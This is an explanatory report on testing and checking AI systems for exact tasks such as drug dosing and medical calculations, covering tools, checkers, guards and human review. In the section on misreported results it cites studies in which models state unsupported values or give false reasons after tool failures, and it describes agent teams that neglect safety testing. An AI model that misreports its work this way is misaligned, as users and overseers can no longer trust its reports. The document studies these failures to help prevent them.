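Rabanser and colleagues add that engineers normally define reliability as the chance of working without failure for a set time under set conditions. They say that, for a general-purpose agent, nobody has yet settled what counts as failure or what conditions to assume. This is less of a problem for exact tasks. The hospitals have defined what counts as a wrong dose, and they can count how many orders of each kind they receive.

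### Wrong reference answers

To score a system, testers compare its output with a reference answer that they treat as correct. Suppose the pharmacists who prepare the reference answers get 1 in 1,000 wrong. A perfect dosing service would appear to make about six errors in 6,000 cases, and would fail the test. But if a service makes the same mistake as a pharmacist, testers will count a wrong dose as right.

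Even world experts make such mistakes. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each with an answer that a grader could check but a model could not easily guess. Where an answer was a formula, the problem usually asked for its value at given inputs, so that grading did not require a language model to judge whether two formulas were equivalent. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and code execution, solved 49 of the 50. Chandra and colleagues had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they went back to the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. In every such case, the corrected solution matched the model's answer.

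The score of 98% is less precise than it looks. Each model ran only once under each set of conditions, and one error in 50 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%. Two of the questions also left a convention unstated, so the graders had to accept more than one answer.

Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can raise a system's score but never lower it. Testers also have to recheck some of the answers marked right, to find errors that the system shares with its reference answers. Shared errors are less likely when an answer is hard to guess, as in this case. But some of the experts had used AI tools to help solve their problems, so a reference answer could contain a model's mistake.

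Faulty reference answers can also distort other measures. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks in the customer-service test, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. With the faulty tasks included, models looked considerably less accurate and more overconfident, because some confident, correct answers were marked wrong. Researchers have also found wrong reference answers in MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, and in tests of database queries.

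For the dosing test, two pharmacists could work out each dose separately, without seeing the service's answer, and a third could settle any disagreement. The hospitals would then recheck every case where the service's answer differs from the agreed dose, and a random sample of the cases where it matches.

### Testing after release

Once the service is in use, the orders and the model may change. The hospitals cannot rely on staff to report wrong doses, because many errors go unnoticed. Drug regulators have a similar problem with side effects, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that their guidance advises against using voluntary reports to estimate how common a side effect is. Pharmacists can avoid this problem by recalculating 500 randomly chosen doses a month. That gives 6,000 checks a year, which is enough to confirm the target again if they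 find no errors.

Any change to the model or its prompt calls for another test. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations build automatic reliability tests into the process for releasing updates, and review the effect of even minor prompt changes. If the developer updates the model four times a year, four full tests would take 24,000 orders, nearly a quarter of the annual total. It takes less work to run the old and new versions on the same fresh orders and have pharmacists check only the doses that differ. When the doses match, any error is one the old version makes too, and the hospitals already have a limit on how often that happens. The developer should also keep the old version available in case the new one fails.

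The hospitals also need to decide in advance how many errors will make them stop the service and return to manual calculation. At the tolerable rate of 1 in 2,000, audits of 500 doses find an error about once every four months, so halting at the first error would stop an acceptable service several times a year. The table compares three higher thresholds, assuming independent errors and, in the bad case, a tenfold rise in the error rate.

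| Errors in one month's audit that trigger a halt | Chance of a needless halt in a year, at 1 in 2,000 | Chance of a halt within three months, at 1 in 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28% | 98% |
| 3 | 3% | 84% |
| 4 | under 1% | 57% |

A threshold of three seems a reasonable compromise, but it is slow to trigger a halt. At an error rate of 1 in 200, the service would cause about 2.5 serious harms in three months. If the error rate only doubled, the monthly audits would have a 16% chance of triggering a halt within a year, so the hospitals should also keep a running yearly total to catch smaller deteriorations like this. They may want to halt after a single error if it is serious enough, such as a tenfold overdose.

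Larger audits make sense just after release and after each update, when an unexpected fault is most likely. If pharmacists check 2,000 doses in the first month and the hospitals halt the service at the fifth error, they have a 97% chance of catching a tenfold rise in the error rate that month and less than a 1% chance of stopping a service that meets its target.

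## Handing calculations to a program

Tool offloading is the most direct way to lower the error rate on tasks that involve a calculation. The model reads the request and writes the reply, but a conventional program does the calculation.

### From request to result

Developers give the model a list of tools that describes what each one does and which inputs it needs. To use a tool, the model writes a short structured text with the tool's name and inputs. The surrounding software recognises this text, runs the program and adds the output to the conversation. The model then writes its reply. The table shows these steps for an order of 15 mg of a drug per kilogram of body weight, for a child who weighs 12 kg.

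| Step | In the example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model reads the request | The user wants a single dose in mg | The model works out the answer itself and never calls a tool |
| The model picks a tool | A weight-based dose calculator | It picks a calculator meant for something else |
| The model extracts the inputs | 15 mg/kg and 12 kg | It takes a wrong value, unit or date from the text |
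| The program computes | 15 × 12 = 180 | The program has a bug |
| The model reports the result | "180 mg" | It miscopies the result, or invents one after the tool fails |

A correct program makes no arithmetic errors. If someone has checked the program's formula, the model doesn't have to supply it either. Other errors are still possible because the model generates the tool call and the reply one token at a time. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) also lists a less obvious failure, in which an AI agent identifies the right tool but never runs it.

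An extraction error is a wrong value, unit or date taken from a text and passed to a tool. If the model misreads the child's weight as 21 kg, the calculator correctly multiplies 15 mg/kg by 21 kg and returns 315 mg, which is the wrong dose. Extraction errors usually go unnoticed because the program's output looks the same whether or not the inputs were right.

### Arithmetic with and without tools

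The method dates from 2022, when researchers developed Program-Aided Language Models and Program of Thoughts. Both prompt a model to write its solution as a short program, which an ordinary interpreter then runs. Many commercial assistants now do this on their own for larger calculations.

Without tools, even strong models have made mistakes in sums that any computer gets right. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 10,000 additions each, with numbers of up to 100 digits. Every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most already made some errors at 20 digits. Typically, a model shifted one number by a few places, or got a carry wrong where a column added up to 9 or 10. These two mistakes explain 63% of GPT-5's errors and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it usually wrote a short script and did much better. It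 still made errors when it didn't run code or miscopied the result.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably add more reliably. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (Liu and Ran, 2026) tested two more recent models on 2,000 word problems, each requiring two to six additions, subtractions or multiplications of three- to six-digit numbers. The models attempted every problem once in prose and once by writing a program in the language Lean, with their extended reasoning switched off.

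| Model | All problems, in prose | All problems, with a program | Hardest problems, in prose | Hardest problems, with a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.9% | 97.9% | 76% | 94% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.6% | 97.1% | 21% | 92% |

Almost all the programs ran, so most of the remaining errors came from programs that calculated the wrong thing. In a separate test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, all 500 Python programs ran and 25 gave wrong answers. Writing a program can also lower accuracy. On one outside set of maths questions, Qwen3-8B scored 81% with programs and 86% in prose, and about one program in ten failed to run.

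Handing calculations to a program helps so much because models are far better at reading numbers than at multiplying them. In *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026) gave models the same multiplication problems as text, images and audio. The models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, but their accuracy at multiplying was often close to zero once problems were about as long as one five-digit number times another. However, reading two numbers from a clean image is much easier than finding the right weight in a long patient note.

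A model's wrong answer to a multiplication can also be close enough to look right. *Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) tested five small models, which got between 25% and 61% of the answers right when multiplying numbers of up to four digits without tools. For one of them, Qwen3.5-2B, the wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. Someone who checks only that an answer is about the right size would accept most errors like these.

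### Missing calls and misreported results

A tool helps only if the model calls it. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) compared when models used a calculator with when they needed one, and found a mismatch on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic questions, depending on the model. Many mismatches are needless calls, which waste time but rarely cause errors. In *To Call or Not to Call* (2026), most models called the calculator more often than they needed on a multiplication test. For four of the six models, the calculator corrected nearly every wrong answer and almost never spoiled a right one. But one model skipped most of the calls that would have helped, and another changed 166 right answers to wrong ones.

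Developers can prevent a model from skipping a tool call by having the software require one before the model may reply. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, required Gemini 2.5 Flash to call a tool, then had the tool return nothing usable. They asked the model for values it could get only from the tool, such as an account balance. In 14.1% of 688 cases, the model either stated a value without warning that it was unsupported or gave a false reason for not answering.

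Whether the model misreported a result depended almost entirely on whether the tool reported its own failure. When the tool returned an error message, the model never misreported the result. When the tool reported success but returned "[REDACTED]" in place of the value, the model misreported it 45.3% of the time. Requiring the model to state whether retrieval had succeeded before it answered cut the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.87%. These were lookups rather than calculations, but a dose calculator should likewise return an explicit error, not a blank or a zero, if the patient's weight is missing.

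A tool can also return a wrong number. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 300 arithmetic problems, which the models solved 85.3% of the time without tools. When the output of the models' code was altered by a factor of up to two, sometimes with its sign reversed as well, the models passed on the wrong number 35.5% of the time. They did so almost as often (33.5%) on problems they could solve alone. The rate for individual models ranged from about 5% to 60%. Some models wrote the right answer in their reasoning and still gave the user the wrong one.

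Instructions to verify the tool's output made this less common. But a model that used its own answer whenever it differed from the calculator's would bring back the arithmetic errors that the calculator removes. It is safer to make sure the tool is correct before relying on it.

### Recall, arithmetic and extraction

The most detailed evidence on offloading calculations comes from medical calculators, which are formulas or scoring tables that turn facts about a patient into a number. The usual test is MedCalc-Bench, released in 2024, which covers 55 calculators. Each case has a patient note and a question asking for a particular result. An answer from an equation must be within 5% of the reference answer, and a score must match it exactly.

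The benchmark's calculators contained errors, some of which had made its reference answers wrong. Krohn-Grimberghe (2026), in *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think*, compared all 55 calculators with clinical sources and fixed more than 20 errors. In one calculator, which scores a patient's other illnesses, the misspelling "liver_diease" meant that liver disease never added points. Another used a factor of 0.13 for fentanyl patches where the current figure is 2.4. A few fixes replaced an outdated version of a formula rather than correcting a mistake.

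Krohn-Grimberghe then ran the test with the formula included in the prompt. On 1,100 cases, this raised the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, from 51.9% to 81.5%. Adding guidance on how to read the notes raised it only to 82.0%. GPT-5.2-Thinking, a much stronger model that had search and other tools, solved 140 of the 198 cases that GLM-4.6V still got wrong.

Together the two models solved 94.7% of the cases. Of the 58 that neither solved, 19 had faulty reference answers or scoring and 10 were ambiguous. Counting all 29 as correct raises the score to 97.4%. Krohn-Grimberghe treats these two figures as lower and upper estimates of the best achievable score. Both rest on the untested assumption that GPT-5.2-Thinking would also solve every case that GLM-4.6V solved.

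From these results, Krohn-Grimberghe divides the benchmark's difficulty into three parts:

- Recalling the formula accounts for about 30 percentage points, which is the gain from supplying it.
- Arithmetic accounts for 5 to 13 points, based on the gap between the GLM models with the formula and GPT-5.2-Thinking.
- Extraction accounts for the remaining 3 to 5 points.

The figure for recall may be too low. Both GLM models could run Python, and GLM-4.6V may have done so without instructions, which would have raised its starting score. GLM-4.7 started at 36.0% and gained almost 50 points on a sample of 275 cases. The division between arithmetic and extraction is even less certain. GPT-5.2-Thinking is probably better at both reading notes and calculating, so some of the gap attributed to arithmetic may be due to extraction.

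### Why one wrong input matters

*Tool-Augmented Large Language Models for Reliable Medical Calculation from Patient Notes* (Zhong, Luo and colleagues, 2026) separated extraction from calculation. For each of the 55 calculators, GPT-5.5 looked up the rules and wrote a Python program. For each patient note, a small model, Qwen3-8B, then filled in a fixed form with the program's inputs, and the program computed the answer.

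On a corrected version of the benchmark, Qwen3-8B extracted 97.47% of the inputs correctly, but only 86.73% of the final answers were right. When trained to answer directly, Qwen3-8B got only 69.5% right. Anthropic reported a similar score to the first, 86.24%, for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a larger general-purpose model that wrote and ran its own Python for each case.

Final accuracy is lower than input accuracy because a case usually needs every input to be right. The 55 calculators have 328 inputs, or about six each. If errors were independent, all six would be right in 0.9747⁶, or about 86%, of cases. The actual result is close to this only by coincidence, because just 80 of the 146 wrong answers involved an extraction error. In the other 66, the inputs were right but the program or the form of its answer was wrong. Extraction errors therefore spoiled 7% of cases rather than the 14% that the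 formula predicts, either because they tended to occur together or because some did not affect the answer.

When doctors use the HEART score for patients with chest pain, the effect of missing a risk factor depends on how many the patient has. The score includes one point for one or two risk factors and two points for three or more. In one note, the model found diabetes and high blood pressure but missed high cholesterol, which the note implied only by mentioning the drug atorvastatin. The program therefore counted two risk factors instead of three and returned a score of 4 instead of 5. With four risk factors, missing one would not have changed the score.

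Extraction errors occurred in 7% of all cases here, more than Krohn-Grimberghe's estimate of 3 to 5 points suggests, although a larger model would probably make fewer. A weight-based dose needs at least two inputs, so even a system with a perfect calculator can misread each input only about once in 4,000 times if it is to get no more than 1 dose in 2,000 wrong. Qwen3-8B got about 1 input in 40 wrong, 100 times too often, though a medicine order is usually easier to read than a patient note.

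### Why eight test cases are not enough

Putting a formula in a program does not help if the model writing the program gets the formula wrong. When GPT-5.5 wrote the 55 calculators from memory, the programs gave the right answer in 74.45% of cases, even with the correct inputs. When it looked up the rules first and could repair its programs after testing them, accuracy rose to 94.91%.

Zhong and colleagues tested each program on eight randomly chosen cases, with up to four rounds of repair. Eight cases can reveal a badly broken program, but a program that is wrong for one patient in ten still has a 43% chance of passing all eight. By the same reasoning as the rule of three, eight correct answers show only that the error rate is probably below about 31%. Eight cases also have a 66% chance of missing a rule that affects one patient in 20. Reusing the same cases after each repair weakens the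 evidence further.

One bug got through in a program that converts a dose of one steroid into the equivalent dose of another. The program searched the drug's name for "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone", which contains that word. It therefore treated hydrocortisone as cortisone and returned 4.89 mg instead of 6.03 mg, about 19% too little. For a small, fixed formula, a developer can test every rule and boundary, and sometimes prove the program correct.

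### A wrong unit, computed correctly

Even a perfect program will compute a wrong answer from a wrong unit. The Cockcroft–Gault formula estimates creatinine clearance, a measure of how well the kidneys filter the blood, which doctors use to adjust the doses of some drugs. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* traces it to a 1976 study of 249 men in hospital. For a man, the formula is

clearance in mL/min = (140 − age) × weight in kg / (72 × creatinine in mg/dL)

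One of Zhong and colleagues' cases is an 87-year-old man who weighs 48 kg and has a creatinine level of 1.4 mg/dL. His clearance is 53 × 48 / (72 × 1.4), or about 25 mL/min. For a woman, the result is multiplied by 0.85.

Many laboratories instead report creatinine in micromoles per litre (µmol/L). One mg/dL equals 88.4 µmol/L, the conversion factor used in *The effects of aging on the renal function of a healthy population*, so the same man's level would be 124 µmol/L. *Glomerular Filtration Rate Assessment in Children* gives a version of the formula for this unit, with 0.814 in place of 72. A model can therefore find both the number and the formula in reliable sources and still combine them wrongly.

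| What the model passes to the program | What the program computes | Clearance |
|---|---|---|
| The right values | 53 × 48 / (72 × 1.4) | 25 mL/min |
| Creatinine of 124 µmol/L, entered as 124 mg/dL | 53 × 48 / (72 × 124) | 0.28 mL/min |
| Weight of 106 lb, entered as 106 kg | 53 × 106 / (72 × 1.4) | 56 mL/min |

The program does the arithmetic correctly every time. A result of 0.28 mL/min would mean the man's kidneys had almost stopped working, so a simple limit on plausible values would catch it. A result of 56 mL/min is ordinary enough to pass that limit, and could lead a doctor to prescribe as if the man had more than twice his actual kidney function.

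Using an old measurement can cause an error of the same size. Krohn-Grimberghe describes a man whose creatinine was 1.0 mg/dL at a clinic visit and 2.0 mg/dL when he came to the emergency department six days later. The correct input was the second value, but GLM-4.7 used the first, which raised the calculated clearance from 30 to 61 mL/min.

A developer can reduce unit errors by having the program accept a creatinine level only with its unit and do any conversion itself. The model then only has to copy "124 µmol/L" from the note. This does not help if the note gives no unit or the model copies the wrong one.

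### Choosing and chaining calculators

The questions in MedCalc-Bench specify which calculation to do, but doctors often ask vaguer questions, such as how likely a patient is to have a stroke. *MedMCP-Calc* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave 23 models 118 tasks of this kind, along with a hospital database, web search and Python. The models had to decide which calculators to use and find the data themselves. Claude Opus 4.5, the best of them, chose 67% of the necessary calculators on average, and only 34% of the calculators it used gave the right result. Newer models would probably do better.

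Many models hardly used the tools. GPT-5 averaged 0.06 Python calls per task, compared with 3.93 for Claude Opus 4.5. Zhu and colleagues link greater use of Python to more accurate results, but running code is not enough. Llama-3.1-70B averaged 3.41 Python calls and got only 1% of results right. When the researchers trained a small model to look up each formula, query the database and calculate in Python, it found 71% of the necessary data, up from 9%, but still got only 15% of results right, up from 3%.

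In *MedCalc-Pro*, Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared cases that need one calculator with cases that need several. Their own system, using the open model gpt-oss-120b, got 80% of results right when the question named a single calculator, but 60% when the model had to identify several calculators from a general question. With one named calculator, nearly all the errors they counted were in the inputs, and about 8% of them were unit conversions. With several, 79% of the errors came from missing a calculator, choosing the wrong one or adding an unnecessary one.

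Some calculators also need another calculator's result as an input, so an early mistake can make the final answer wrong. On 62 such cases, gpt-oss-120b with a standard step-by-step method got 77% of the intermediate results right, but only 12% of the final ones. Zhao and colleagues' system raised these figures to 87% and 76%. It works out which calculator has to run first, and checks that each input is present, has the right type and unit, and agrees with the patient's record. Without these checks, it got only 65% of the final results right.

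Developers can avoid most selection errors by limiting what a service does. A service that only computes weight-based doses needs only one calculator, which its developer can specify in advance instead of leaving the choice to the model.

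## Checking answers before they are used

On many tasks, such as drafting a contract clause or finding a relevant court case, the model has to produce the answer itself because a calculator can't. The developer can still add a checker that accepts or rejects each answer before it reaches the user.

Checking helps when it takes less work than producing the answer or is more reliable. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some searching, but one multiplication confirms that 83 × 97 is right. The surest way to check the sum of a column of figures is to add the column again, which takes as much work as adding it the first time. Omissions also take a lot of work to check for. A reader can quickly compare each drug on a list with the patient's record, but has to go through the whole record to find a drug that the list leaves out.

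### What a checker does to the error rate

The result depends on the model's error rate e, the checker's miss rate m (the share of wrong answers it accepts) and its false alarm rate f (the share of right answers it rejects). The share of accepted answers that are wrong is

e·m / (e·m + (1 − e)(1 − f))

Suppose 2% of the model's answers are wrong (e), and the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers (m) and rejects 5% of right ones (f). Of 10,000 answers, 200 are wrong, and the checker accepts 20 of them. It also accepts 9,310 of the 9,800 right answers. So 20 of the 9,330 accepted answers are wrong, or about 0.21%.

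The checker also rejects 670 answers, of which 490 are right, so a reviewer will find nothing wrong with nearly three in four rejects. If the false alarm rate rises to 20%, the error rate among accepted answers barely changes (0.25%), but the number of rejects more than triples. The accuracy of accepted answers therefore depends largely on the miss rate, while the false alarm rate determines how much extra work the checker creates.

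A checker would need a miss rate of about 2.3% to reduce a 2% error rate to 1 in 2,000. By the rule of three, confirming that miss rate requires the checker to reject about 130 wrong answers without missing any. A model that is wrong 2% of the time needs about 6,500 cases to produce that many. Testers can save time by planting errors, but planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.

Developers often send a rejected answer back to the model for another attempt. This works well if the model's errors vary from one attempt to the next. If the model always gets a particular case wrong, however, each attempt is another chance for the checker to accept a wrong answer. A checker that misses 10% of wrong answers has a 65% chance of accepting one within ten attempts. Limiting retries to one or two avoids most of this risk.

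### Kinds of checker

The table lists common checkers, roughly from strongest to weakest.

| Checker | Example | Errors it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup in an authoritative record | Search for a case in the court's own database | A real entry used wrongly; mistakes in the record |
| Recomputation by a different method | Square a number to check a square root | Wrong inputs that both methods use |
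| Range limit | Reject a body weight of 700 kg | Wrong values that are plausible |
| Second model | Have another company's model solve the problem, and compare | Errors that both models make |
| Repeated runs with a vote | Ask the same model five times and take the most common answer | Errors the model makes nearly every time |
| Person | Have a pharmacist read the answer | Plausible errors, especially when the reviewer is tired or trusts the system |

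The first three are conventional checks, whose main advantage is that a developer can work out in advance which errors they will miss. For example, an old check on multiplication compares the remainders when each number is divided by 9. It catches about eight in nine random errors but never swapped digits, because swapping two digits changes a number by a multiple of 9. It would accept 108 instead of 180 as the product of 15 and 12. A developer who knows this can add another check for swapped digits.

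A lookup can show that a court case exists but not that it supports the argument. Range limits, including the dose limits in hospital software, stop only large errors, as the kidney example showed. A proof checker confirms that every step of a formal proof follows from fixed rules. It is stronger than any of these checks, but only where someone can state the requirement precisely.

The last three can catch errors that no simple rule describes, such as a misread sentence. Their miss rates have to be measured and can change with the cases, the model or the time of day.

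### Guards around a model

In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue for relying on conventional checks, which they call guards. Testing alone, they say, cannot establish very low failure rates. Engineers of critical systems normally gain the remaining confidence by understanding in detail how a system works, but nobody can yet do this for a model that learned its behaviour from examples. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest trusting the model as little as possible and relying on a guard simple enough for engineers to verify, so that it does not matter how the model produced an answer that passes.

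One example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a fixed block of airspace. A model flies the aircraft, while a conventional navigation system tracks its position. If the aircraft is about to leave the block, a conventional guidance system takes over, so the protection works no matter how the model fails.

The guard works because the aircraft's position can be determined without AI. A self-driving car's guard would need the positions of pedestrians, and getting those from cameras and other sensors generally takes a learned model. In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. Its sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and never correctly predicted her path. A guard that relied on the same classifications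 would have had the same problem.

Designers can sometimes get around this with a cruder guard, such as automatic emergency braking that reacts to any obstacle ahead. But many accidents are not frontal collisions, and braking hard for every cardboard box is itself dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding a second AI system between the first and the guard, to steer around hazards early so that the guard rarely has to act. Designers can also change the task, for example by running a shuttle bus on its own fenced track, where it does not need to recognise pedestrians.

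Guards have a similar limit on exact tasks that involve text. A guard can recompute a tax bill from amounts in a database, but if a model has to read the amounts from a scanned letter, the guard won't catch the model's extraction errors.

### Correlated errors

Where no conventional guard is possible, developers often add a second or third checker. As with the nurses' checks on doses, the benefit depends on how many of the first checker's misses the second catches. The table continues the example of a 2% error rate, with two checkers that each have a 10% miss rate and a 5% false alarm rate. It assumes their false alarms are independent.

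| Share of the first checker's misses that the second also misses | Errors that both miss | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1% | 0.02% |
| 50% | 5% | 0.11% |
| 100% | 10% | 0.23% |

In the last row, the second checker is worse than useless. One checker alone gave 0.21%, and the second only rejects more right answers.

Even unrelated checkers can make correlated errors, because some cases are hard for all of them. Suppose each of two checkers misses 1% of errors in easy cases and 46% in hard ones, and a fifth of the errors are in hard cases. Each checker then misses 10% of errors overall, but 4.2% get past both, about four times the 1% that independence would predict. Bloomfield and Rushby make the same objection to the claim that two different systems, each failing once in 10,000 uses, would fail together only once in 100 million. They accept that using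 different systems usually helps, but say it is very hard to show how much.

Language models share errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both were wrong | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
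| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same company, were similar in size or had the same underlying design. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after allowing for these factors. Switching to a better checker from another company may therefore help less than expected.

These figures cover only cases where both models were wrong, so they are not miss rates. Suppose a second model answers every question itself and accepts the first model's answer if the two match. If it is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it misses 30% of the first model's errors. Questions without a short list of options allow more ways to be wrong, so chance agreement should be rarer. Some of the apparent agreement may also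 come from faulty reference answers, which make two models that are both right seem to share an error.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too. They underestimated the accuracy of stronger models, because they could not credit a right answer to a question they got wrong themselves. The researchers recommend checking each pairing of model and grader against known right answers.

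Having models criticise each other's work can also fail because none of them takes responsibility for the whole. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, compared a single AI agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases while keeping costs below a limit that made this impossible. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agent's.

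The researchers then added reviewers in several arrangements, including one in which the programmers reviewed each other. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap, even when the reviewers had instructions to consider the safety of the whole system. Teams were less likely than a single agent to run the finished program on real data, and less likely to fix the harm they found. The most reliable remedy was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with the power to change any file, and to give every agent a written safety specification.

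The study covered only Anthropic's models, and it measured how agents traded safety against cost, not how often they got exact answers wrong. Its result is still a good reason to have one checker test the final output, because reviews of the separate parts may miss a fault in the whole.

### Voting over small steps

Voting among repeated runs lowers accuracy when the model's most likely answer is wrong. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, accepting the first answer to lead by three votes lowers its success rate to 23%. If it is consistently wrong on 1 case in 1,000, no number of votes will bring its error rate below 0.1%.

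Voting is very effective when errors vary between runs. The puzzle that Meyerson and colleagues solved without an error had 20 disks, which takes 2²⁰ − 1, or 1,048,575, moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without extended reasoning, which got about one move in 1,000 wrong. At that rate, requiring the winning answer to lead by two votes would leave a 65% chance of at least one mistake in the puzzle, while the three-vote lead they required left about a 0.1% chance. Each vote added to the required lead makes an error on a given move about 1,000 times less likely, so much longer tasks need only slightly larger leads.

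This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which was nearly true. When the researchers ran the model twice on the same 10,000 moves, it never got the same move wrong both times. But in the full puzzle, a few moves were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds to settle. The first two votes were also both wrong more often than they would have been if errors were independent. Many of these shared errors came from answers that were badly formatted or unusually long. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong about one time in ten. Meyerson and colleagues discarded such answers instead of repairing them, which removed many of the shared errors.

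The puzzle suits voting unusually well. The prompt included a strategy that determines every move, so the model never had to plan. Each step had one right answer, and software could compare votes exactly. The model needed to know only the current position of the disks and the previous move. The researchers knew every right answer in advance, so they could measure the error rate on a sample and set the required lead in votes accordingly. A few lines of ordinary code would solve the puzzle, but the researchers wanted to study long chains of steps.

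Preparing a company's tax return, for example, has few of these features. Someone has to decide what the steps are, and a mistake in the plan affects everything after it. Two good answers may differ in wording, so another model may have to judge whether they match, and that model will make errors of its own. Some steps are far harder than others, and one step that the model usually gets wrong is enough to spoil the result. Meyerson and colleagues got promising early results on multiplying large numbers when models also voted on how to divide up the task, but left open which important problems can be split into steps this small.

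### People as checkers

People can notice errors that nobody thought to write a rule for, but they also miss many simple ones. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, ran a randomised trial in which 30 US pharmacists decided whether the pills in a photograph matched a reference image. Each pharmacist made 100 decisions alone and 100 with advice from an image-recognition system. Half of the pharmacists saw only the system's match or no-match result, and the other half also saw its confidence in that result.

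| The system's advice | Correct decisions, alone | Correct decisions, with advice | Correct decisions, with advice and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly reject the wrong pills | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrongly accept the wrong pills | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Rightly accept the right pills | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Wrongly reject the right pills | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

The pharmacists had a miss rate of 18.8% and a false alarm rate of 5.4% when working alone. By the formula above, a checker with those rates would reduce a 2% error rate to about 0.4%. The pharmacists' performance improved with good advice and mostly worsened with bad advice.

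The evidence on wrongly accepted pills is limited. Each pharmacist saw only two such cases with advice, so 76.7% and 83.3% represent 23 and 25 correct decisions out of 30. The pharmacists also judged different images when they worked alone. Nearly a quarter of the photographs showed the wrong pills, far more than in a real pharmacy, which probably kept the pharmacists more alert than usual.

Other studies found larger effects on tasks that require more judgement. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had each had 20 hours of training in using AI critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT, which they were free to ignore. Doctors who received error-free suggestions scored 84.9% on average, while those who received deliberate errors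 in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers, and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

This tendency to accept a machine's output too readily is called automation bias. Human review is still useful despite it. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists found clinically significant fabrications in 6.5% of a model's responses. Cardiologists who oversaw the model usually caught its fabrications and made fewer errors overall with its help. However, the 6.5% comes from the cardiologists' own reports, so it probably leaves out any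 fabrications they missed.

Reviewers are more likely to defer to a system when its answers are hard to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer was easy compared with solving the problem alone. A developer can make checking easier by showing each input next to the passage it came from. A reviewer can then compare "12 kg" with the nurse's note in a few seconds instead of searching the whole record.

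Some developers ask reviewers to reach their own answer before they see the model's, but the evidence for this is mixed. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which doctors made more accurate diagnoses this way, and another in which veterinary radiologists did worse because they rarely changed their first opinion. For an exact task, answering first also means that the reviewer repeats all the work.

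Review time varies widely between tasks. In Lester's study, pharmacists took about 5 to 9 seconds per decision with advice, and only those who could see the system's confidence were usually faster than pharmacists working alone. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes, cites simulations in which clinicians spent an average of 4.5 minutes correcting each draft. Checking 10,000 answers would take about 17 hours at six seconds each, but 750 hours at 4.5 minutes each. The effort can be worthwhile, as the same review reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in machine-transcribed notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

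Long hours of review cause fatigue, which short experiments rarely capture. Lester and colleagues, whose sessions lasted about an hour, cite earlier research showing that people become less vigilant during long, repetitive work. They also note that the average US community pharmacy dispensed about 1,215 prescriptions a week in 2022.

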